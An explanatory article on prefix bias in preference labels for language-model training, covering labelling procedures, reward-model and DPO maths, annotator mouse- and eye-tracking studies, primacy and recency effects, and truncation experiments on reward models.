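# Prefix bias in human preference labels: how the opening of a response affects its rating

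## What preference labels are and what prefix bias means

Prefix bias is the tendency to give the opening of a text more weight in a judgment than it contributes to the quality of the whole. The term is used in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers show a person two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and record the answer as a preference label. A training set can hold hundreds of thousands of these labels, and if many labellers share a habit, such as judging a response mostly by how it starts, the model can learn it from the labels.

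*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes a pair of responses that illustrates the concern. The prompt asks for help understanding how US presidential elections work. One response apologises for not knowing and suggests Google. The other begins "Sure! I did a Google search", names a government website, and explains the Electoral College in two confident paragraphs. The explanation contains errors that are easy to miss, such as giving 270 as the total number of electors, when the total is 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. The test set labels the apology as the better response because it is honest and the explanation is misleading. Anthropic's preference models, which predicted which response a person would choose, scored the explanation much higher.

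If an annotator had also chosen the explanation, the label would record only that choice, not the reason for it. The annotator may have liked the helpful-sounding first line and skimmed the rest, which would be prefix bias. They may instead have read every word but not known how many electors there are. They may even have spotted the error and still thought a flawed explanation more useful than an apology. The models' mistake could also have causes other than the first line. The whole explanation looks well informed, and Bai and colleagues suspect that human-written text of this kind was unlike anything in the training data.

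### One choice for two whole responses

Anthropic's labelling procedure was typical. A crowdworker wrote a message to the model, saw two possible replies, and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The interface also asked how strong the preference was. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on this kind of training, describes an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. For training, Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary and of equal weight.

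Anthropic's researchers didn't expect the crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers roughly 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The choice is also only relative, so, as Lambert points out, the preferred response may be wrong if the other one was worse.

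*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) had new annotators judge 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. The chosen responses averaged 142 words and the rejected ones 130, so each choice covered about 270 words. In one pair, the prompt asks for interesting flavourings for beef patties. An annotator chose a response that starts more or less on topic, with mayonnaise and mustard, but goes on to discuss using mayonnaise as a weapon. The rejected response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. Mouse tracking showed that the annotator had lingered on the line about the weapon, although the label alone might suggest that they stopped after the first sentence.

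Annotators can also mark which part of a response has which problem. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argues for this, partly because people find it hard to compare two outputs overall when each has a different mix of faults. Most preference datasets don't have such marks.

A choice also may not always reflect a preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the validity of human feedback, draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever was salient. The first line of a response is an obvious candidate for a salient cue. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many labels are probably sound when one response is clearly better, which suggests that an overweighted opening would distort labels mostly when the responses are close in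 quality.

### From labels to scores

Training turns the choices into numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule that gives each response a score and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and $A \succ B$ means that the judge prefers $A$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two scores, $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$, into the probability that the judge prefers $A$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 for $A$ gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

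A reward model is a model that learns these scores from labels. Its training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, $y_w$ is the response that won, $y_l$ the one that lost, $\phi$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The loss falls as the winner's score rises above the loser's, and the push is strongest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Any feature that helps to predict the winner will lower the loss, wherever in the response it sits and whether or not it has to do with quality. Bai and colleagues found that the scores of their helpfulness models matched the crowdworkers' rates of choice very well. That is a match to the choices, though. If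 crowdworkers overweight openings, a reward model that does the same will look well calibrated.

Developers then train the language model itself, called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, to earn high scores without drifting far from a fixed earlier version, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The standard measure of drift is the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. When this step uses reinforcement learning, all positions in a response ordinarily share one coefficient (*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, 2026), so training reinforces or discourages good and bad sentences in the same response equally.

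Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result: the policy that best trades reward against drift has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

in which $\beta$ sets how tightly the policy must hold to the reference model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt. Both responses share it, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. The part that remains is the implicit reward of a response, and for the policy in training it is

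$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

It is positive when the policy finds the response more probable than the reference model does. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this quantity in place of the score, so it contains only the two language models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

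A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a response is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Splitting the sum after the first $k$ tokens gives one reward for the opening and another for the continuation. Suppose the winner in one pair leads by 2.0 on the opening and trails by 0.5 on the continuation, while in another pair the openings tie and the winner leads by 1.5 on the continuation. The total lead is 1.5 in both pairs, so the loss is also the same, about 0.20. The label therefore constrains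 only the total lead, not how it is divided between the opening and the continuation.

In some cases, a model trained on whole-response labels can still identify the tokens that made a response better or worse. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and planted two errors in it, an inflated salary and a management title. In a model trained by DPO on whole-summary labels, the token rewards changed mainly at the planted errors. The example was hand-picked, and the paper presents it as qualitative.

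It is tempting to read prefix bias straight off these token rewards. If the first few tokens carry most of the total, surely the opening is overweighted? The same paper contains a reason for caution. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$, each term of the sum equals

$$\beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $r_t$ is the token's own reward and $V_t$ is, roughly, the reward still to be expected just before token $t$. A first token that adds nothing by itself but makes a good continuation more likely will collect credit for that continuation in advance. The split between tokens isn't unique either, since one can shift reward from one position to the next without changing any preference between whole responses. And *Se-DPO* (2026) warns that a large token reward can be noise, at positions where the reference model was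 unsure what to write.

### Prefix bias and early signal

Lambert describes prefix bias as the case where the beginning of a response "disproportionately drives the preference". We can define "disproportionately" by comparison with a judge who reads both responses to the end and weighs each part by its contribution to overall quality. A judgment shows prefix bias when the rater gives the opening, meaning the first $k$ tokens or the first sentence, more weight than this judge would. The opening can deserve more weight than its share of the words. For example, if someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, a correct first sentence may deserve most of the credit for a long reply.

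A toy version of the Bradley–Terry model makes the definition sharper. Let $d_o$ be the lead in overall quality that response A gains over response B through its opening, and $d_c$ the lead it gains through its continuation, and let the judge choose A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(w_o d_o + w_c d_c)$$

The full reader weights the opening and the continuation equally ($w_o = w_c$), while a judge with prefix bias gives the opening more weight ($w_o > w_c$). If A opens better than B but continues much worse, with $d_o = 1$ and $d_c = -2$, a judge with both weights at 1 picks A about 27% of the time. A judge with $w_o = 3$ and $w_c = 1$ picks A about 73% of the time, and so usually prefers the worse response.

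Early signal means that the opening of a response predicts its label, which can happen without any bias. One writer usually produces the whole response, so a response that starts well tends to continue well, and labelers who read both responses in full will tend to prefer the one with the better opening. The two continuations may also be so similar that the openings rightly decide the label. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models trained on the first half or less of each response can match models trained on the full text. This is good evidence of early signal, but it can't by itself show whether the openings were informative or overweighted. Conversely, if nearly every response in a dataset began with the same pleasantry, even a strong bias towards openings would change few labels, because the openings would hardly differ.

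The value of an opening often depends on the continuation, although the toy model treats the two as separate. In the election pair, the claim to have searched Google is useful only if the facts that follow are right. So nobody can simply look up $d_o$ in a dataset. The more direct approach is to change the opening, hold the continuation fixed, and see whether the judgment shifts more than the new opening justifies.

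Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), whom Lambert cites for the term, use "prefix bias" more narrowly in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They put a short identity statement such as "I am a woman." in front of an otherwise unchanged response and check whether a reward model's preference shifts. It did in every architecture they tried. Because the statement adds nothing to the answer, any consistent weight given to it is too much, so this is a special case of the broader sense. But the experiment tests reward models, not the people who label responses, and Kumar and colleagues note that real preference data doesn't normally include such statements.

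Prefix bias is easy to confuse with two other biases. Position bias is the effect of the order in which a judge sees the two responses, and it can be large in model judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts when four model judges had to pick a winner. Length bias is the effect of how long a response is. *One Bias After Another* (2026) defines it as a difference in reward that length alone produces when correctness stays the same, which is similar to the definition of prefix bias above because both measure bias against a standard.

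### Whose preferences the labels record

Of the three preference datasets that matter most here, only the first has labels from people who compared two responses.

Each human label in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data records one crowdworker's choice between two responses written by language models. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness. In another 44,000, crowdworkers were asked to provoke the model and pick the *more harmful* reply, so their choice marks the worse response.

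The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) has 385,000 preferences from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. The responses are comments people wrote on a post, and the dataset infers preferences from votes instead of asking anyone to compare pairs. A comment counts as preferred over another if it was posted later but has a higher score, since the earlier comment had more time to collect votes. (One line in the dataset's documentation reverses this order, but the explanation and the data fields support the version given here.) Voters may not have read both comments, or finished either. Scores are also public, and a high score tends to attract more votes, so an SHP label reflects both people's own judgments and their reactions to other people's votes.

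*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains no human labels. It has about 64,000 prompts, each answered by four models from a pool of 17. GPT-4 saw all four answers at once and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and had to give a reason for each rating. Developers commonly turn such ratings into preference pairs by matching the top-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback picked the human favourite in 66.7% of HH helpfulness pairs, so the ratings track human choices to some extent. At that level of agreement, GPT-4 and human readers could still treat openings quite differently, so an overweighted opening in UltraFeedback is primarily evidence of a bias in GPT-4.

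## How annotators read the two responses

Anthropic's preference data records which response crowdworkers chose, but not how they read the two responses. The closest substitute is the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues, which used 1,000 pairs from the same data. In that study, people read the start of a response more completely than the end. We would expect this if openings carry too much weight, but careful readers who recognise a bad response early would produce much the same pattern.

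### Skipping towards the end

To build a dataset called PreferRead, De Langis and colleagues recruited 300 native English speakers through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. They paid each person $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of responses, and three people judged each pair. The screen showed a prompt and two responses in random left-right order, with all the text blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it. The researchers asked people to read carefully and as normally as they could, and recorded how long the cursor stayed on each word. They excluded stays under 160 milliseconds, when the cursor was probably just passing, and stays over four seconds, when the reader may have been distracted.

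People rarely skipped words at the start of a response, apart from the label "Assistant:", but skipped more as the response went on. Skipping increased more steeply in the responses they rejected. On average, they skipped 21.71 words in a rejected response and 15.63 in a chosen one. De Langis and colleagues take this to mean that people often decide before they finish reading, and that they recognise the weaker response early.

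These numbers are fairly modest, since a typical response in the sample had about 136 words and someone who skipped 22 of them still saw most of the text. By another measure, people dwelt on only about 55% of the words in the responses, but they dwelt on only 59% of the words in the prompt, and readers pass over short or predictable words even when they are paying attention. The two measures must also define a skipped word differently, since 45% of a typical response would be about 60 words, not 22. Some people may still have stopped very early, which the averages would not show. The sample also left out the longest tenth of the items, which people are presumably most tempted to skim.

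In 54% of trials, annotators went back to the prompt or a response for at least a second after leaving it. They went back to the response they ended up choosing in 38.4% of cases, compared with 25.4% for the one they rejected and 26.1% for the prompt. Among people who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a final check before submitting. If so, these people had mostly made up their minds by then and were looking for confirmation rather than reconsidering both responses. People did not re-read more when the two responses were similar in meaning.

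Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other. Those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the responses, and they read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Overall agreement was low. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the new choices matched the original labels 59% of the time. Annotators didn't favour the response in either position.

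Annotators read almost the same share of the words whether they agreed (58%) or disagreed (57%). De Langis and colleagues infer that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the labels. That may be right, but agreement is a weak test of label quality, because three people who all judge by the first sentence would agree. The figures also fit poorly with the more reassuring idea that people mostly skim when the choice is easy, since they should then read less of the pairs they agree on.

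### Eye tracking without the blur

Blurred text takes more effort to read. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, left the text legible and used webcams to estimate where people looked, while also recording mouse activity. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 1,336 questions, 695 of which came with two responses side by side. The workers picked topics they wanted to know more about and asked their own questions, which is closer to ordinary chatbot use than judging someone else's conversation.

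The early part of a response again received more attention on average than the rest, but not always the very first words. People concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand response, but on the left-hand one they concentrated on the end of the first line and the start of the next few, so they looked mostly at the top middle. Chang and colleagues conclude that page layout changes where people look.

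One possible explanation is that the opening words of the right-hand response and the end of the left-hand response's first line are both near the middle of the screen, where eyes may rest anyway. That wouldn't explain the attention to the start of the following lines, though. Webcam error could also play a part. De Langis and colleagues chose mouse tracking partly because webcam calibration is unreliable for reading. Chang and colleagues used large type and required 70% accuracy at calibration, but an error of a few words could still make it unclear whether someone looked at the first five words or the next five.

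Response length strongly affected how people read. They spent more of their time on the early part of long responses and progressed slowly. With short responses, they reached the end quickly and then reread the text, giving a large share of their attention to the end. When Chang and colleagues pooled all lengths, attention was still concentrated near both the start and the end, whereas in PreferRead it declined steadily. The rating questions were directly below the responses, which may have drawn people's eyes to the last lines.

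The averages describe few readers well. Individual records show many jumps back and forth. When Chang and colleagues grouped the records by shape, they found that some people read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then went back, and some barely read the response. Twenty-seven people did 80% of the tasks, so the averages depend heavily on the habits of a small group. Chang and colleagues had removed 24 of the 83 workers after checking how much of the text each had viewed and how well they summarized the conversations. An ordinary labelling project without such checks might have more people who barely read.

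The further someone read into a response, the more likely they were to prefer it. Chang and colleagues explain that people tend to finish a response they like, which is why the researchers use reading records as a training signal. This fits de Langis and colleagues' finding that people skipped more in rejected responses. But reading more of a response could also lead people to find more to like in it.

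In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker, which is more precise than a webcam. Their 24 participants, all with at least a master's degree, read two responses to each prompt, one at a time, rated each, and then picked the better one. The responses averaged only 58 words. Participants spent more time per word on rejected responses than on chosen ones, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This is compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that people spend more time in total on a response they like.

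For this comparison, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used the chosen and rejected labels from the original dataset, not their own participants' choices. The result therefore shows how people read text that someone else had rated worse, and is only indirect evidence of how their reading relates to their own verdict. A model that predicts eye movements from the wording alone also predicted slightly longer reading times for rejected responses, so part of the difference probably comes from the text rather than the act of judging. But on pairs where participants had been unanimous, the real readers' times still differed significantly, while the model's predictions did not.

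The main analysis in *OASST-ETC Dataset* averages over all the words in a response, so it can't show whether openings got more attention. Position might even explain the result, because the chosen responses were longer, and if people skim the end of a longer text, its average reading time per word goes down. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues released the order and screen position of every fixation (a pause of the eye on the text), so other researchers could check this.

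### Why early text might count for more

Psychologists use *primacy* to mean that early information influences a judgment more than late information, and *recency* to mean the reverse. Solomon Asch's *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946) contains the best-known demonstration of primacy. Asch told 34 people that someone was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. He read the same words in reverse order to another 24. Those who heard "intelligent" first mostly described an able person with some shortcomings, while those who heard "envious" first mostly described a person whose problems hampered their abilities.

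Asch argued that the first words set a direction and people interpret later words to fit it. "Critical" sounded more like a strength in someone introduced as intelligent, and more like a fault in someone introduced as envious. In another experiment, he presented the first three traits and the last three as belonging to two different people, then revealed that they belonged to one person. Of the 52 people in this group, 32 found it hard to combine the traits into one impression, compared with 9 of the 24 who had heard all six together.

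The opening of a response could similarly affect how annotators interpret the rest. A caveat in the third paragraph might seem honest after a confident, accurate first sentence but evasive after a clumsy one. Asch's listeners showed this effect even though they heard every word, so an annotator could read both responses to the end and still give the openings too much weight. The mouse and eye tracking used in the reading studies would not detect this.

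Not everyone showed the effect. When Asch had another 24 people hear the list in both orders, 14 said their impression had changed and 10 said it hadn't. Some of the 10 explained that they had waited for the whole list before forming a view. In another experiment, a list of mostly good traits ended with "evasive". Some people gave the word little weight or left it out, but one said it changed their entire idea of the person. A jarring enough ending can apparently overturn a good start for some readers.

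Changes of meaning can't fully explain primacy, because primacy also occurs with numbers. In *Number averaging behavior* (1970), people saw numbers one at a time and guessed the average only at the end. The earlier numbers had more influence on their guesses. A seven means the same thing wherever it comes in the sequence, and an average has a correct answer, so people were clearly giving the earlier numbers too much weight.

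So far this all points towards primacy. The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a belief-adjustment model that can produce either effect. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* gives its basic rule, which in slightly different notation is

$$B_k = B_{k-1} + \eta_k\,(s_k - R)$$

Here $B_k$ is how strongly someone believes a claim after the $k$-th piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The strength of that piece is $s_k$, $R$ is the reference point it is compared with, and the weight $\eta_k$ controls the size of the adjustment. When people judge whether each piece counts for or against the claim, $R$ is 0 and $s_k$ runs from −1 to 1. Leaving out two constants for individual sensitivity, the weight is $1 - B_{k-1}$ for favourable evidence and $B_{k-1}$ for unfavourable evidence. The same unfavourable evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak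 one, which Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues highlight in their summary of the model in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*.

Suppose an annotator's belief that a response is good starts at 0.5, and they then read a strong paragraph ($s = 0.4$) and an equally weak one ($s = -0.4$). If the strong paragraph comes first, belief rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.42. If the weak one comes first, belief falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. The response gets a better rating when its good part is last, which is a recency effect. In general, for favourable evidence of strength $a$ and unfavourable evidence of strength $b$, the final beliefs differ by $ab$ between the two orders, wherever the annotator started. The recency effect therefore grows as the evidence conflicts more sharply. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found this pattern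 in experiments, and training people to understand the task didn't remove it. The model also predicts that order makes no difference if both paragraphs are good, and *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) draws the same prediction from it.

The calculation assumes that people revise their belief after each piece of evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn expected that when people give a single judgment at the end of a short series of simple items, they anchor on the first item and make one adjustment for all the rest, which produces primacy. They also expected people to become less sensitive to new evidence over a long series, which favours the early items too. But if the material is complex, people may update step by step even when they are asked for a judgment only at the end, which again produces recency.

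An annotator gives one verdict at the end, which points to primacy, but about complex text, which points to recency. Long responses would push back towards primacy. The model therefore doesn't give a clear prediction for preference labels, and other evidence on sequential judgments is mixed too. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) describe an argument by Hastie and Park that judgments people form as information comes in tend towards primacy, while judgments from memory tend towards recency. Annotators have the text in front of them, so this would favour the opening. On the other side, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave the most recent outcome disproportionate weight. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* lists earlier studies of how people infer causes that found primacy, recency or no effect at all. (Language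 models can show primacy too: in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the same evidence moved four models' probability estimates further when it came first.)

Early stopping is a simpler explanation. Reading takes effort, and at some point an annotator decides that the rest of a response isn't worth it. De Langis and colleagues call this "cognitive economy". Their participants received the same fee however much they read, so every paragraph they skipped raised their hourly pay. Early stopping would explain why skipping increases towards the end and why people skip more of the response they reject. Researchers could test it against Asch's account, because any bias from early stopping should disappear when annotators read everything.

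Psychologists have often explained anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary starting number on later estimates, with a related idea, that people adjust away from the number but stop too soon. If so, people with less time should end up closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports four studies with 898 people that couldn't confirm this. The effect of stopping early doesn't depend on that theory, because annotators can't give weight to a paragraph they never read. But the result is a reason not to assume that being hurried makes annotators give the opening more weight relative to the other parts they read.

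### From reading to rating

Skipping the end of a response harms a label only if the unread text would have changed the annotator's choice. In the pair about US presidential elections, an annotator who stops partway through the apology for not knowing misses very little, but one who stops after the claim to have searched Google doesn't see that the response gives the wrong number of electors. In both cases, the mouse record shows only that the annotator stopped early.

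Even a sensible shortcut can produce biased labels, as the toy model from the previous section shows. Suppose that a lead of $d_o$ on the opening predicts, on average, a further lead of $\rho d_o$ on the continuation. An annotator who reads only the openings should then estimate the total lead as

$$d_o + \rho d_o = (1+\rho)\,d_o$$

If $\rho = 0.5$ and response A opens better by 1, the estimate is 1.5, and the annotator picks A about 82% of the time. Judging from the opening may be a good way to save effort across many pairs. But if A's continuation is worse by 2, someone who read everything would usually pick B. The opening then has too much influence on the label for this pair, even though the annotator used it reasonably.

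How much ordinary annotators skip is hard to judge from PreferRead, because hovering over blurred text is slower than normal reading. In a pilot survey with 68 responses, 20 people mentioned the mouse tracking, and 7 of them complained that it slowed them down. The extra effort gives people more reason to stop early, so the study may overstate skipping. But people may also read more carefully when they know that software is tracking them. Anthropic's original crowdworkers differed in another way, since they were judging replies in their own conversations. The webcam study didn't blur the text and still found extra attention to the early part of responses, so the blur can't be the only cause, at least for long responses.

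A randomised experiment would give a more direct answer. Researchers could write two openings that convey the same information in different tones, attach each to the same continuation, and randomly assign which version each annotator compares with a fixed rival response. If annotators chose one version more often, tone alone would have shifted their choice. No published study appears to have done this with human raters, so it appears that nobody has measured how much an opening by itself changes their preferences.

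Some experiments have tested related effects. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) had people compare variants of the same text that differed in word choice, to see whether raters favour the words that language models overuse. According to the paper, detecting such slight preferences across randomly generated variants would take an extraordinarily large number of ratings. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators' judgments change with the order in which they see items. This makes order effects within a response more plausible, but the finding concerns the order of tasks, not sentences.

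By a standard calculation, the experiment on openings would need about 3,100 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in how often a response wins. PreferRead has close to that many, but the experiment would need somewhat more if each person judged several pairs. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% would take about 20,000 judgments, roughly a sixth of the number of helpfulness comparisons Anthropic collected.

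## How well the opening alone predicts the label

Annotators read the start of a response more completely than the end, so the start may largely decide which response they choose. Researchers can check this with a truncation test, in which they cut off the ends of the responses and measure how much less accurately a model predicts which one was preferred. Small reward models lose little accuracy when trained on only the first half of each response, and they still do much better than chance with a tenth of the text. However, openings would predict an unbiased judge's choices almost as well.

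### Training on cut responses

Qi and colleagues ran the most extensive truncation experiments. They used three common reward-model training datasets, all with responses written by language models: Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2, a version of UltraFeedback with the ratings converted to pairs, and RLHFlow-pair-data-v2-80K-wsafety. They made copies of each dataset that kept only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the tokens in every response, and left the labels unchanged. They then trained a reward model on each copy with the Bradley–Terry loss, starting each time from gemma-2b-it, a small Google model.

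The results were tested on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models with 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model is right when it gives the better response a higher score, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The Chat section has 358 pairs in which one ordinary chatbot answer is clearly better (*RewardBench*, 2024). Chat Hard has 456 pairs with trick questions or subtle differences. The 740 pairs in Safety test whether the model gives higher scores to refusals of dangerous requests and to real answers to harmless ones. The 1,431 pairs in Reasoning compare correct mathematics or code with incorrect attempts.

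The reward models learned from truncated responses, but RewardBench tested them on complete ones. The experiment therefore measures whether training on openings can teach a model to recognize good responses, which isn't quite the same as whether a response's opening predicts its label. A model might learn from openings that preferred responses tend to have clear, relevant sentences, and then reward such sentences anywhere in a response.

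The table shows the totals Qi and colleagues report, in percent. The number in brackets is the plain average of the four section scores, which is how *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes RewardBench's overall score.

| Training data | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 (75.9) | 75.88 (75.7) | 76.35 (75.2) | 70.00 (69.7) | 69.92 (70.5) |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 (71.1) | 73.27 (72.6) | 71.94 (72.4) | 70.18 (70.2) | 63.55 (65.0) |
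| RLHFlow | 65.96 (67.0) | 72.16 (72.1) | 69.71 (70.3) | 62.44 (62.8) | 55.62 (60.6) |
| SHP | 70.08 (69.4) | 70.56 (70.0) | 69.89 (67.9) | 68.82 (65.8) | 67.12 (65.1) |

Qi and colleagues added SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments, to check whether the pattern was a side effect of how language models write. A language model builds on its own earlier tokens, so a poor start might spoil the rest. People wrote the SHP comments, yet a reward model trained on only the first quarter of each comment scored just three points lower in total than one trained on full comments. Qi and colleagues conclude that machine writing can't be the whole explanation, which seems right. But the opening of an SHP comment could predict its rating either because good writers start well or because Reddit voters stop reading early. The SHP models' scores in Reasoning also had little room to fall, since even the model trained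 on full comments scored only 56%.

### What the totals hide

The reported totals don't match the averages of the section scores, and for two datasets this changes whether training on shortened text beats training on the full text. Qi and colleagues highlight that the Skywork model trained on 40% of the text beat the one trained on all of it, by 76.35% to 75.85%, but with plain averages it lost by 75.2% to 75.9%. For UltraFeedback, keeping half the text is an improvement only with plain averages. All of these gaps are small. With this many prompts, sampling error on a total is roughly 0.9 points, so a half-point lead doesn't show that cutting helps.

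The section scores changed much more than the total. Skywork's Chat score fell from 0.807 (289 correct pairs) to 0.732 (262) when the model learned from the first half of each response, and to 0.587, not far above guessing, when it learned from the first 33%. Chat most resembles everyday chatbot use, and in that section the first half of a Skywork response was not an adequate substitute for the whole. The UltraFeedback model's Chat score, by contrast, rose slightly at 50%, from 0.795 to 0.810. Skywork's total stayed level because its Reasoning score rose from 0.704 to 0.777 at 50% and to 0.810 at 40%.

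RLHFlow has the most striking gain, about six points on the reported total at 50%. Nearly all of it comes from Reasoning, which rose from 0.598 to 0.837, while Chat and Safety fell slightly and Chat Hard barely changed. It seems unlikely that never seeing the ends of solutions would make a model that much better at judging mathematics and code.

A formatting difference in the benchmark may explain the jump. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that in every RewardBench mathematics pair, the correct solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect one has it under an "# Answer" heading. A reward model that scored solutions only by this format would get every pair right if it gave higher scores to boxes, and every pair wrong if it gave them to headings. When they swapped the two formats, accuracy on these problems could drop from above 95% to 73%.

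Mathematics makes up half of the Reasoning score, so a 48-point change in mathematics alone would produce the whole RLHFlow jump. Final answers usually come at the end, so cutting responses in half removes most of them from the training data, along with anything the model could have learned from them about answer formats. This explanation is a guess. Scoring mathematics and code separately would be an easy way to check it, but Qi and colleagues give only the combined figure.

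The pattern is clearer when Reasoning is excluded. Training on only the first half of each response lowers the average score over Chat, Chat Hard and Safety by 2.8 points for the Skywork model and 1.1 for the RLHFlow model, but raises it by 2.5 for the UltraFeedback model and 1.1 for the SHP model. The second half therefore adds little for these models. With only the first quarter, all four score 3.5 to 8.6 points lower than with full responses.

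Neither the paper nor its appendix reports repeated training runs or error bars. Some of the scores look noisy, such as the Skywork model's Reasoning score, which falls from 0.810 to 0.706 and then rises to 0.745 as more text is cut, although less text should rarely help. Differences of a few points in a single section could easily come from random variation between training runs.

A more serious gap is that Qi and colleagues didn't train any models on the last half or a random middle stretch of each response. They conclude that the signal is concentrated in the early tokens, but their experiments only show that the early tokens contain enough of it. If the last half worked just as well, the signal would be spread throughout the response.

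The cuts also preserved the responses' relative length. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, keeping half of each leaves 200 and 100, so the chosen response is still twice as long. A reward model that had learned to favour longer responses could therefore still do so, however much was cut. Keeping the same number of tokens from both responses would have avoided this.

The result also depends on the reward model. A small model may detect whether a response is fluent and relevant but miss a factual error in its fourth paragraph, so including that paragraph would barely improve its predictions even if the annotators had based their choice on it. The top model in *RewardBench* scored 89%, well above any of the models that Qi and colleagues trained, and a stronger model might lose more accuracy from the same cuts.

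### Down to a tenth of the text

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues tested reward models on UltraFeedback's own labels. They trained separate models for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, the four qualities GPT-4 had rated. With full responses, the models agreed with the label in 88% of pairs on average. Agreement was still 88% with only the first half of the tokens, then fell to 87% with the first 40%, 85.5% with 30%, 79.5% with 20% and 70.5% with 10%.

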